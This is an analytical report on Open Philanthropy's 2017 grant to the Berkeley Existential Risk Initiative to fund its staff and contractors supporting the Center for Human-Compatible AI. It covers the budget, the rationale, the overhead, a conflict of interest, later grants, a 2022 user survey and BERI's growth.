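# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for core staff and support of CHAI

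## The grant: who gave what to whom, and for which costs

In July 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on their giving, recommended a grant of $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI was a charity, then about five months old, set up to help people who work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Roughly two fifths of the money was for BERI's small staff. The rest was for contractors whom BERI would hire to help the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

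Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. On 12 June 2017 it announced that it had become an independent organisation, and the BERI award came within weeks of the separation. It later dropped "Project" from its name, and since November 2025 it has called itself Coefficient Giving. Its staff investigate possible grants and "recommend" them, and its partner donors, mainly Good Ventures, pay for them. The BERI award was small by Open Philanthropy's standards, at less than half of one percent of the well over $100 million in grants it recommended in 2017.

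CHAI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, studies how to build advanced AI systems that stay under human control and act in line with human values. The university announced the centre on 29 August 2016, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million toward the launch, its biggest grant on AI risk up to then, as the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported. That money went to the university, and Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*. The 2017 award to BERI added a second source of support for CHAI, about 7% of the size of the launch grant, which reached the same researchers without passing through the university's accounts.

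The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes BERI as a US public charity that gives university research groups free services. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, created it, and it became a legal entity in February 2017. Its first funding, the $50,000 Critch had requested, came the next month. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations for work on the far future, gave $14,838.02, all it had at the time. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest, according to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017). The July award was eight times as large as that first round.

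### The award and its date

The public record of the grant is an Open Philanthropy page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which lists the amount, the award date of July 2017 and the grant investigator, Daniel Dewey. The grant was meant to support BERI's work with CHAI. It would help BERI hire contractors and part-time employees for the centre and help pay the core staff who did the hiring and dealt with CHAI, "and possibly with other 'clients' in the future". Open Philanthropy used an outside charity because, it said, universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on support services.

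Dewey reviewed that page but did not write it, and BERI's staff also reviewed it before publication, so it is best read as a description both parties accepted. It came out about five months after the award, going by the date of 15 December 2017 in Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

The grant dates from 2017, although that lag and a budget that ran well into the following year make it easy to place it in 2018. BERI had asked for money for "the next year and a half", which from July 2017 would run to about the end of 2018. When Open Philanthropy later recommended $705,000 to BERI for further work with CHAI, it listed its earlier support as that of July 2017 and January 2019, and there is no sign of a separate award in between. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records the January 2019 grant as $250,000 for machine learning engineers.

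The donor may have paid the grant some time after the funder recommended it, and tax returns narrow down the payment date only a little. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a digest of the charity's annual filings, lists revenue of $8,278,780 for 2017 and $1,668,068 for 2018. Either year's revenue could include a payment of $403,890, and the digest doesn't list donors.

The return of Good Ventures, the most obvious payer, is more informative. Siviq's *Good Ventures* lists fourteen domestic grants for 2017, which add up exactly to the $182,019,773 that Good Ventures reported for domestic grants that year. BERI is not among them, so Good Ventures did not pay BERI directly in 2017. By far the largest grant, $172 million, went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for the grantmaking of the Open Philanthropy Project Fund. Given the fund's size and purpose, BERI's money probably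 came through it, but another donor could have paid. Neither return gives a reason to redate the award.

### The budget

The award matches, to the dollar, the main request in the grant proposal that BERI wrote in 2017. BERI split its costs into blocks, each covering a year and a half:

| Part of the request | Eighteen months | Average per month | In the award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI's core operations | $162,490 | about $9,000 | Yes |
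| Contractors for CHAI | $241,400 | about $13,400 | Yes |
| Main request | $403,890 | about $22,400 | Yes |
| "Stretch" request: more contractor work | $245,810 | about $13,700 | No |

Core operations took about 40% of the award and the CHAI contractors about 60%. BERI therefore budgeted 67 cents for its own running costs for every dollar of help it planned to buy for CHAI, which would be a high overhead for an established service provider. Counting the whole grant as help for CHAI would substantially overstate that help.

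However, the core staff were not going to work for CHAI alone. BERI expected to support several AI safety organisations over the following year and was already developing a few small projects with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, so some of the $162,490 was an investment in a new organisation. BERI's stretch request would also have doubled the money for contractors, to $487,210, without adding any core costs. If the funder had agreed to everything, the core share would have dropped from 40% to 25%. The same few part-time staff might not have managed twice the contractors, but on BERI's own figures the core team was close to a fixed cost, so it looked expensive relative to the smaller award.

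Open Philanthropy's award covered none of the stretch money, which would have paid for more hours from many of the same contractors, with CHAI or with other researchers BERI knew. BERI's long-term ambition was to have enough contract staff on call to provide almost any help a researcher might want, matching whatever a company might offer its employees to make them more productive. Its examples included office snacks, travel bookings, grants for visiting researchers, and workshops or courses in mathematics and computer science.

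BERI had little other money when it applied. It put its available funds at roughly $50,000: about $30,000 in unrestricted money on hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan "to be paid back in 2017". It is unclear from the wording whether BERI was the lender or the borrower; if it was the borrower, its real reserves were smaller. The total is what BERI had in mid-2017, not the $50,000 that Critch had requested in the spring, although some of the money may well be the same. At the planned rate of spending, it would have covered core operations for five or six months, or core and CHAI work together for a little over two.

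This is also why BERI wanted a year and a half of funding at once. Nearly all its costs were for people, and it thought contractors would be hard to recruit unless it could guarantee funds for at least a year of work. It was also reluctant to commit its core staff to projects that might run out of money halfway. BERI drew up scenarios for shorter and longer periods too. It admitted that it did not yet have "a robust track record" as an organisation, and pointed instead to what its staff had done elsewhere.

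In December 2017 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme, which passed money on to other organisations, and two other donors gave $100,000 each without restrictions, according to *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn's gift accounts for most of the $8.3 million in the 2017 tax return. Because his gift was for grants, the $200,000 in unrestricted gifts is the better comparison with the core support that Open Philanthropy had recommended five months earlier.

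### The posts

In mid-2017, BERI had a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors who helped with events and internal work. The director was a full-time AI safety researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week running the charity.

The money for core staff was meant to keep this team going and enlarge it slightly, ideally with one to two years of pay secured. BERI named three posts. A part-time deputy director would take work off the executive director and might eventually succeed him. A part-time operations manager would replace the current one and look after payroll, legal compliance, donations and the onboarding of new staff. A contract writer and editor would handle the website, outside correspondence, internal policies and grant proposals. These staff would support CHAI's research only indirectly, by finding, paying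 and managing the people who worked on it.

Those people were to fill six contract posts, which BERI listed "roughly in order of priority":

1. **Machine learning engineer.** This person would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published AI results in a form CHAI could use, turn theoretical algorithms into working programs and measure how well different algorithms performed.
2. **Special projects.** A generalist would take on sporadic tasks. BERI's examples were researching design firms and picking out ergonomic desk set-ups.
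3. **Event coordinator.** Someone in the San Francisco Bay Area would find venues, handle registration and run the logistics on the day.
4. **LaTeX typesetter.** LaTeX is the system in which most computer scientists write their papers, and this contractor would save researchers the time they spent on formatting.
5. **Python developer.** Python is the usual programming language of machine learning. The developer would review code and sort out conflicts between software packages.
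6. **Illustrator.** The last post was for clean, attractive graphics in papers and talks.

Unlike the other roles, the engineer's work of reproducing results and implementing algorithms is close to research, and a graduate student might otherwise do it as part of a project. The typesetter and the event coordinator would take over chores. The order of the list suggests that BERI thought technical help mattered most, although it ranked the Python developer below both the generalist and the typesetter.

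BERI also wrote, in bold type, that it wanted to hire engineers and other staff to work with CHAI on "AI virtual assistant software" and related research. CHAI expected its work to improve the understanding of how to control advanced AI systems and align them with human values. A virtual assistant is at least a natural place to study that, since it has to work out what its user wants. But BERI did not explicitly link any of the six posts to the software, and it gave no design, timetable or separate budget for it. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant does not mention the assistant. It lists research engineers, software developers and research illustrators as examples of people BERI might hire. These are the first, fifth and last posts in BERI's order of priority.

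BERI was fairly confident of its totals, but within the budget for any one collaboration it intended to be "quite flexible" and to move money to whichever roles seemed most valuable. The figure for each post on the list was therefore a planning estimate, not a promise to hire. BERI could have spent the whole $241,400 on engineers and nothing on illustration and still have done what it said it would do, so an unfilled post is weak evidence of failure.

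As the proposal was worded, this freedom applied only to roles within a collaboration. BERI claimed no similar right to move CHAI's share into its own core costs or to another research group, so the division between $162,490 and $241,400 matters more than any breakdown within those amounts.

Trial periods make it even harder to tell how the money was divided among the roles. BERI's policy was to test people on small projects, typically for two months, before giving them larger ones. It had budgeted for several trials per role because it expected some to fail, so part of the collaboration budget would pay for contractors who did not stay. BERI planned to record its contractors' hours and share those records with its funders in confidence, so Open Philanthropy could in principle see how the money was divided, but the public could not.

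## How a charity outside the university supports a group inside it

BERI calls its arrangements with academic research groups "university collaborations". As a charity outside the university, it hires people, buys things and organises events for a research group free of charge. It takes over some of the administrative and technical work around the research, while the researchers remain university staff or students and still decide what to study.

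### From a request to a service

In 2017, researchers who had noticed a gap brought it to BERI as potential partners, and BERI discussed with them whether it could help. The executive director then vetted every task for "impact and replaceability", in consultation with advisers. Replaceability presumably meant whether someone else, such as a department's own designer, would do the job if BERI turned it down.

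When a task passed, BERI looked for a contractor. It used two-month trials to find out who was capable, reliable and communicative. It called this "try before we buy" and thought a small charity could run such trials with far less paperwork than a university. BERI then paid the contractor, and the researcher got the work. BERI described its help as "inexpensive" in 2017 and as "free" in later calls for applicants.

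A group that gets help for free may ask for things it hardly values, whereas its willingness to pay for an illustrator, for example, would give some indication of what the illustrations are worth to it. The director therefore has to screen out requests that a price would otherwise discourage. BERI planned to record the requests it received and its reasons for accepting or refusing them, and to ask researchers for estimates such as hours saved or interruptions prevented. But the result it most expected was that its collaborators would feel "satisfied and supported", which it considered a useful proxy for success as long as it had chosen the right collaborators. Satisfaction is a weak test, since most people are satisfied with competent free help.

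### Gifts, regrants and fiscal sponsorship

Donors can support the same researchers in other ways, the simplest being a gift to the university, like the one that launched CHAI. The university then holds the money and follows its own rules for hiring and purchasing.

In regranting, a charity passes donors' money on to another organisation, which decides how to spend it. BERI's grants programme, to which Tallinn later gave, worked this way. BERI announced the programme in September 2017, with grants of $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute. In January 2018 the programme awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality to help it buy a venue, according to the *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. That regrant, about twice the size of Open Philanthropy's whole award, did not require BERI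 to hire an engineer or book a room.

In fiscal sponsorship, a charity houses a project that has no legal entity of its own, takes in donations for it, signs its contracts and employs its staff. A university lab doesn't usually need this, because it is already legally part of the university. But it may need outside help with things the university does slowly or not at all.

### The workshop and the website

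By the time it applied for the grant, BERI had two finished or running jobs for CHAI to point to.

CHAI held its first annual workshop on Friday 5 and Saturday 6 May 2017, according to Rice. It had scheduled the event at short notice and partly outside business hours, and university staff were not available to help set it up. BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, a Berkeley administrator who assisted Stuart Russell, wrote that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". More money for the university would not have solved the problem by itself, because CHAI already had a multi-million-dollar grant but lacked someone who was free at the right hours and a quick way to hire them.

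Kone also thought that a long-term partner who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could fill such gaps regularly. That is an argument for paying BERI's core staff as well as its contractors, because a new coordinator for each event would have to learn the same rules from scratch.

Smitha Milli, who was about to start a PhD at Berkeley, had built and maintained CHAI's website. That same May, she was first author, with Russell and two others, of a paper on whether robots should always obey people, so working on the website may well have taken time from her research. BERI lent CHAI a web developer who needed almost no supervision and usually made changes the same day, faster than Milli had. CHAI was already trying to hire a web developer through Berkeley, and BERI's developer filled in until it could.

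Both accounts rest on testimonials in BERI's own grant proposal, from people who had just received free help, and neither includes the number of hours saved. The basic facts are still easy to believe. A bigger limitation is that both jobs were small and fairly routine. BERI's first priority for CHAI was a machine learning engineer, and it did not yet have an example of that kind of support.

### The funder's argument

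Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in two sentences and left one step unstated, which is that the services would speed up research. With that step put in, the argument has four premises:

1. Universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support.
2. Such support speeds up research.
3. BERI can provide it to CHAI.
4. BERI may later be able to provide it to other academic institutions.

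Open Philanthropy described the difficulty with university spending as "our impression" and cited no study. The manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, explaining the March 2017 grant on the EA Funds website, also expected a body independent of any university to move faster, and added that it could help several organisations at once. The most concrete examples are in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), an EA Forum post by BERI's director. They are hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying monthly software subscriptions, paying contractors abroad and buying from a supplier that the university doesn't support.

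All of this comes from BERI or its funders. When Open Philanthropy funded BERI to take on more groups in 2024, it repeated the point almost word for word from BERI's call for applicants, which adds little evidence. Still, the examples are specific and describe ordinary features of large institutions. Sawyer doubted that research on existential risk faces more red tape than research on poverty or animal welfare. If that is right, the premise applies to universities in general, and the case for a charity like BERI would extend to many other fields.

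There was less evidence for the claim about speed in 2017. Milli's testimonial supports it slightly. The best evidence came a year and a half later, when Open Philanthropy explained its January 2019 grant for engineers by saying that professors and students had persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help. That is evidence about engineers, and much less about typesetters or event coordinators. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such help on CHAI's research before either grant.

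Open Philanthropy based its view that BERI could do the work on the workshop, the website and its opinion of the people involved. It also had some evidence that other institutions might use BERI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then director of research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in support of the proposal that Oxford might benefit from working with BERI "as its capacity grows". Open Philanthropy called wider use "plausible", which seems about right given what it knew, and BERI later worked with groups at Oxford and Cambridge.

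Slow administration aside, BERI argued that it could give some engineering work to contractors, who would gain more from it than young academics. Young academics advance mainly by publishing, and many useful engineering tasks don't lead to a publication. A student who spends two months cleaning up CHAI's code for public release, or rebuilding someone else's algorithm so that colleagues can use it, has little to show a hiring committee. The same work is a good credential for a contractor who wants a job in industry, where employers value finished products.

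The argument is plausible even though BERI gave no figures for how much of this work CHAI's students were doing. But students learn something by implementing algorithms themselves, and a contractor who hopes to work in industry may leave just as they become useful.

### Objections

BERI had almost no track record. In March, the manager of the Long-Term Future Fund had relied on personal trust, writing at EA Funds "I know Critch and believe he can make this happen", and expected to know within a year or two how helpful BERI had been. That was reasonable for a $14,838 grant. Open Philanthropy's award was 27 times as large and came only four months later, too early to judge how helpful BERI had been. In the award's favour, the first tasks were simple, and the trial policy limited what BERI could lose on any one bad hire, though it did not protect against weak management at BERI itself.

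A second organisation also adds its own running costs. Universities charge for overhead too, but a donor can sometimes limit that charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which runs a small grant fund, lets universities claim indirect costs of at most 10% of direct costs. The comparable figure for BERI was 67%.

That comparison is too harsh, because BERI's core staff provide some of the service themselves. In *BERI is Hiring*, a post from around late 2024, Elizabeth broke down a year of her time as BERI's deputy director. She spent 35% of it directly on university collaborations (running hiring rounds, processing payments and reimbursements, and purchasing), 23% on general management and 15% on finance. If the 2017 team had divided its time the same way, about $57,000 of the core budget would count as help for researchers, and the overhead would fall from 67% to about 35% of direct costs. This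 is a rough estimate because it applies one person's timesheet to a different team seven years earlier. Even with this adjustment, BERI looks expensive in 2017 unless its speed was very valuable.

Donors could instead pay the university directly or press it to change its rules. Open Philanthropy was already paying Berkeley directly, and it has since funded Anca Dragan's lab there both directly and through BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative InterACT Lab* records $59,400 through BERI, alongside a gift to the university for the same work. A donor to one research centre has little leverage to change how a large public university hires and buys, and CHAI needed help within months.

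The direct route did work for permanent jobs. Rice records that CHAI got an assistant director, Rosie Campbell, in October 2017, three months after the award. BERI's advantage was therefore greatest for short, urgent or irregular tasks. The advantage is less obvious for an engineer whom CHAI might want for a year or more, although BERI could try out several candidates first.

### Andrew Critch's two roles

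BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, also worked at CHAI, the centre the grant was meant to help. Early in 2017 MIRI, where Critch was a research fellow, announced that he had started a two-year stint at CHAI to help launch its research programme. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that he had been on leave to help launch both CHAI and BERI, and that he had accepted a post as CHAI's first research scientist. Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch* lists him as working full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021. The overlap therefore began before the grant and continued throughout the period it covered.

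Critch's position inside CHAI let him see what its researchers lacked. It also meant that many of the requests he vetted for BERI came from his colleagues. As a volunteer, he was to draw no salary from the grant, so any benefit to him would have been indirect, through better support for the group he worked in.

The consultation with advisers was one possible check. A 2025 version of BERI's *Transparency* page lists a conflict-of-interest policy among the charity's bylaws and a code of conduct for all employees and contractors, but it does not show how BERI handled requests from CHAI in 2017 and 2018. Open Philanthropy's public account of the grant doesn't mention Critch, although the funder very probably knew of his position, since MIRI had made it public and it involved a centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch. Critch still has ties to both organisations on a smaller scale. His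 website lists about one day a week as a research scientist at CHAI and about an hour a month as BERI's volunteer president.

### What BERI offered later

Around 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, BERI invited a wider set of university groups, as well as individual researchers, to apply for its free services. In 2017 it had vetted tasks as they came in, but the application round let it choose whole groups and then help them with whatever came up.

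The services became more everyday. In its 2022 call, BERI offered to buy equipment, food and software, maintain an Uber account for travel, and hire experts for research support. Food and travel had been among its long-term ambitions in 2017. The 2023 call made much the same offer but sought "trial collaborators", apparently so that BERI could try out research groups before committing to them, as it had done with contractors when it began.

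By 2026 BERI's scope was much broader. An older version of its home page described university research groups as its primary focus. The 2026 version lists "fiscally sponsored projects" beside university collaborations, and BERI now offers financial management, human resources, grant administration and compliance help. The old argument about inflexible universities doesn't apply to the sponsored projects, because BERI is itself the institution that has to hold the money and follow the rules. In April 2026 BERI advertised for a deputy director and described the job as work that would be split into five or six roles at a larger organisation, including accounting, legal coordination and cross-border compliance.

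The same advertisement included a job that would have fitted easily into the 2017 proposal. BERI would hire a part-time assistant to help Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics safety lab at Princeton with research operations, publications and outreach. The job paid $35 to $50 an hour for ten hours a week over an initial six months, or roughly $9,000 to $13,000 in total. An extension would depend on raising more money.

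## What followed, and how much of it can be credited to the grant

BERI planned to share its records of requests, contractors' hours and researchers' satisfaction only with its funders. Everyone else has to rely on BERI's news posts, short descriptions of later grants and a 2022 survey to work out what the grant paid for.

### What BERI did for CHAI

Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* draws mainly on BERI's own blog and reports. It runs to April 2018, about nine months into the 18-month budget period, and most of its later entries are about BERI's grants to other organisations. BERI also held two meet-and-greet events in November 2017 and commissioned a programmer, Michael Keenan, to build a tool that converts Google Docs into a format for blogs. In April 2018 it announced a community initiative for the San Francisco Bay Area. Rice lists no engineer, typesetter or illustrator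 working for CHAI, and no work on the virtual assistant.

This means little for small jobs such as formatting papers, which are rarely announced. A new software project with CHAI would more likely have been announced. Going by its abstract, BERI's *Semi-annual report* (2018) covered research assistance and internal operations, along with plans for a "personal assistant program" to save researchers time and attention. That sounds like a service for busy individuals, quite different from the assistant software that BERI had wanted to develop with CHAI. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its later grants for CHAI don't mention the software either. The project probably never started or stayed small, although BERI could have worked on it without saying so.

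At least one experienced administrator joined BERI soon after the award. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (FHI 2017) reported that Kyle Scott was leaving to work at BERI after several years at the core of the institute's operations. The timing fits the staff posts in BERI's budget, but it is unclear whether the grant paid his salary. If it did, a full account of the grant's effect would have to subtract the loss to FHI, which was doing the kind of research that BERI wanted to support.

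The evidence on engineers is better, but it comes from 2019. In January of that year Open Philanthropy recommended money for BERI to hire machine learning engineers dedicated to CHAI, and in November it added a year of support for "machine learning researchers hired by BERI". Any work this money funded should be credited to the 2019 grants. It is harder to tell whether BERI had already filled the engineer's post, its first priority for CHAI, in 2017 or 2018. CHAI could have wanted more engineering help because an engineer had done well, or equally because BERI had struggled to find one. Either way, the $250,000 for engineers was slightly more than the 2017 budget for all six contract posts, so the original sum was probably too small for the engineering help CHAI wanted.

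None of these accounts ties a particular CHAI paper or piece of software to staff on the 2017 grant. Some later projects were linked to both BERI and CHAI. In July 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 to BERI for the MineRL BASALT competition, in which entrants built AI systems that learned from human feedback inside the video game Minecraft. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) includes a biography of CHAI's director, Stuart Russell. But the competition had its own grant, four years after the first award, and BERI may have mostly handled the money.

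CHAI's own growth is also hard to credit to BERI. Its annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017, when BERI supplied the event coordinator, to 150 in June 2020, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2020). But the 2020 workshop was CHAI's first online, which made it much easier to attend, and interest in AI safety had grown since 2017.

### The later grants

Open Philanthropy recommended four more grants for BERI's work with CHAI after the first:

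| Date | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster |
| January 2024 | $1,050,000 | Internships |
| **Total** | **$3,535,050** | |

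The first award is about 11% of the total, and much of the later money was for other purposes. Open Philanthropy expected BERI to use the 2022 grant to buy computing resources, help set up a cluster at CHAI and hire a part-time administrator to help run it. The internship grant pays for interns' stipends, software and computing. Open Philanthropy first set it at $500,000 over two years and had raised it to $1,050,000 by May 2025. The cluster and the internships account for about 62% of the total, and much of that money presumably passes through BERI to suppliers or interns. The grants grew largely because computers and stipends cost more than services such as typesetting, so their size is a poor measure of how highly Open Philanthropy rated BERI's own work.

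Open Philanthropy also funded work through BERI that had little or nothing to do with CHAI. It recommended $210,000 in 2021 and $400,000 in 2022 for summer research fellowships at Stanford, and $40,000 for a language model project led by Samuel Bowman at New York University. Another $300,000, and later $713,000, went toward work on AI standards and risk management. Together with general support for BERI and smaller awards, these grants total about $2 million, excluding the Minecraft competition.

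Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2019, just as the first budget was due to run out, and again ten months later. These renewals are some evidence that the first grant went well. Open Philanthropy could see BERI's private records and ask CHAI's researchers what they thought. If it had found the service useless or badly run, it would probably have stopped, particularly since it could give money to Berkeley directly.

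However, Open Philanthropy justified the January 2019 grant by CHAI's need for engineers and gave no assessment of what BERI had done with the first $403,890. Its page for the November grant contains no assessment either. Daniel Dewey investigated the original grant and these first two renewals, so he was judging his own earlier decision. He may have judged it well, but he wasn't an outside evaluator. A funder committed to CHAI might also keep using BERI because the arrangement already existed and worked adequately.

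The renewals also left a gap in general support. The January 2019 grant paid only for engineers, although the original core funding was due to run out at about the same time. Open Philanthropy next recommended general support a year later, with $150,000 to help BERI establish new collaborations. BERI evidently kept operating in between, presumably with help from other donors.

One of those donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also backed BERI's work with CHAI. In December 2020 CHAI (2020) announced $247,000 from the fund for BERI's collaboration with the centre, and $799,000 for CHAI itself through the university's foundation. About 24% of the fund's money for CHAI therefore went through BERI. That is a sensible division if a research centre can manage most of its costs through its university but needs a flexible outside helper for some. The gift is weaker independent evidence of BERI's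 value than it seems, because the fund had started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, and members of BERI's board advised it.

### The 2022 survey

The closest thing to a measurement of BERI's effect is an anonymous survey of the people it had helped. In January 2022 BERI sent it to 58 people, with at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. They gave these average answers about their projects that had received BERI's help:

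- 35% would not have happened otherwise.
- 54% would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of the researchers' own time or effort.
- 1% became slower or more difficult because of BERI.

If these figures are taken at face value, BERI made a useful difference to 89% of the projects and a decisive difference to about a third. If the same were true of its work for CHAI in 2017 and 2018, the grant would look like a success even with BERI's high overhead.

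The 1% is the rounded average of 23 answers. Twenty-two people said none of their projects had suffered, and one said 20%. The figure depends on that one answer, so it doesn't show that one project in a hundred went wrong. The conclusion that BERI rarely got in the way is still fairly robust, because the average would be only about 4% even if all five people who skipped the question had also answered 20%.

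The 35% is much less reliable. BERI chose whom to survey and deliberately favoured people it had helped recently. Of the 58 it asked, 47 had received help in 2021, and the others had been especially involved with BERI before then. People who had tried BERI once and then stopped using it were less likely to get the survey. Thirty of the 58 didn't reply, and they may have had less to say in BERI's favour. If all 30 had answered zero, the 35% would fall to 17%. That is too pessimistic as an estimate, but it shows how much the figure depends on the missing replies.

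BERI's averages also give each respondent the same weight, so someone with one small project counts as much as someone with twenty. BERI acknowledged in a footnote that this wasn't realistic. It also didn't weight the projects by importance, so a project that would never have happened without BERI's help could be a new research programme or a minor purchase.

The survey question was also hard to answer. Researchers had to estimate what percentage of projects would "probably" not have happened without BERI, and BERI left the word "probably" out of its summary. They had to imagine what they would have done if BERI had said no, and they may have underestimated how often they would have found another way. Without BERI's help, they might also have spent the time on a different project that was just as good, in which case the loss would be smaller than the survey results suggest.

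Most comments were warm. Respondents praised BERI's speed and how little administration it asked of them, and one doubted that they could have set up an organisation without BERI. The few complaints were mild. One person found the advice about 90% good and wished they had sometimes followed their own intuition instead. Another lost BERI's support when they left an organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere. BERI removed identifying details and left out one comment that it couldn't make anonymous.

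The more basic problem with using the survey to judge the 2017 grant is that it took place four and a half years after the award and about three years after the original budget was due to run out. By then, CHAI was one of 14 collaborators, and BERI did not break the answers down by group. Sawyer Bernath had been running BERI since 2020, according to the EA Forum's page on BERI, so the helpful contact whom several respondents praised was probably not part of the 2017 team. The survey is decent evidence that BERI's way of working can be useful, but very little evidence of how well BERI carried it out in its first eighteen months.

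### Whether BERI needed the money

Open Philanthropy's grant may have made no difference, because soon afterward, in December 2017, Jaan Tallinn gave BERI about $5 million, twelve times as much.

But Tallinn's money was for regranting, and BERI would have needed his agreement to spend it on an engineer for CHAI. The nearest substitute for Open Philanthropy's grant was the $200,000 that two other donors gave without restrictions in the same month.

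If Open Philanthropy had said no in July and everything else had stayed the same, BERI would probably have survived, but CHAI would have had little or no paid help in the second half of 2017 and a smaller or shorter programme after that. By cutting back to its core operations, BERI could have made its $50,000 last five or six months, just long enough to reach the December gifts. The $200,000 from those gifts would then have paid for core operations for almost two years, or for the full plan with CHAI for about nine months.

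The grant's most likely effect was therefore an earlier and larger collaboration with CHAI, which is worth much less than BERI's existence. But this assumes that everything else would have stayed the same without the grant, which is doubtful. The December donors may have been more willing to give because BERI already had staff and a major funder. Without the grant, BERI might also have failed to recruit anyone, since it thought contractors would want at least a year of guaranteed work. On the other hand, Tallinn might have covered the gap if BERI had asked. There is no direct evidence for any of these possibilities.

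The gift also affected how BERI spent its time. By the spring of 2018 it had awarded well over $1 million to other organisations. Besides the larger regrants, it put $100,000 into developing a new version of the discussion site LessWrong and smaller sums into two conferences on AI and society. In January 2018 the BERI Support Fund became a separate legal entity, meant to add oversight to the grantmaking. BERI had few people to do all this work. Open Philanthropy's core support may well have helped pay for administering Tallinn's grants, leaving staff with less time for CHAI. BERI's private time records would show how much time went to each, if it kept them as planned.

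In August 2019 BERI announced that it was handing off Tallinn's grantmaking. According to the EA Forum's page, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and roughly $6.7 million from other funders. The 2017 grant was a little over 2% of that total. But it arrived when BERI had almost no other funding, so this share understates its importance.

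### Spread to other universities

In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought it "plausible" that BERI could help other academic institutions. That December BERI helped FHI organise a lunch for AI safety researchers at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, in Long Beach, California. By May 2020 BERI had provided more than $1 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, according to sawyer's *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020). Even if BERI had spent the whole $241,400 on contractors as planned, that would have been less than a quarter of that support.

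BERI's collaborations grew much faster once it invited applications. In July 2020 its three established collaborators were CHAI, FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It added six more on trial, including two small teams at Cornell, a Stanford initiative on existential risk and a student group at Yale. BERI (2024) reported 14 collaborations by January 2022 and 37 two years later, after a year in which it took on twice as many new groups as in any earlier year. In April 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries.

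The 2026 figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier ones, which counted university groups, because BERI's "collaborations" may now include its fiscally sponsored projects. BERI also said that it "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", but didn't make clear whether it had received or paid out that money. Even with a generous allowance for the change in definition, BERI is many times larger than it was when Open Philanthropy backed it in 2017.

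As BERI took on more groups, it also extended the kind of help it had planned for CHAI to other universities. In November 2021 it advertised for a full-time machine learning engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which had joined on trial the year before. The engineer would write a software library for Seldonian algorithms, machine learning methods that let users build in safety constraints. BERI had secured at least a year of funding for the post, which was very close to the job at the top of its 2017 list for CHAI.

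The growth is also relevant to the worry about overhead. BERI had one full-time core employee until 2023, when it grew to two, so one person was running it full-time when it had 14 collaborations. Other staff and contractors were embedded in the research groups, and 14 small collaborations may take less work than a few big ones. Still, this staffing record supports BERI's implicit claim in 2017 that its core costs would stay fairly flat while the help it gave increased. The core support in the first grant looks more worthwhile when judged as an investment in a service for many groups than as the cost of helping one.

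Open Philanthropy's guess was therefore right, but the funder also helped make it come true. It gave BERI $150,000 for new collaborations in January 2020, four months before BERI opened its services to applicants. It gave another $100,000 in general support in 2022 and then $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 cohort. The number of groups BERI helped is also an imperfect sign of how valuable the help was, since it was free.

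The model spread to other universities much more than to other subjects. Most of BERI's collaborations were in AI research in early 2022, when sawyer asked whether global poverty or animal welfare needed a similar charity. One commenter, Peter Wildeford, had the rough impression that researchers who shared BERI's outlook did far less of their work on those causes at universities. If he was right, the model spread less to those causes because there were few suitable groups to help.
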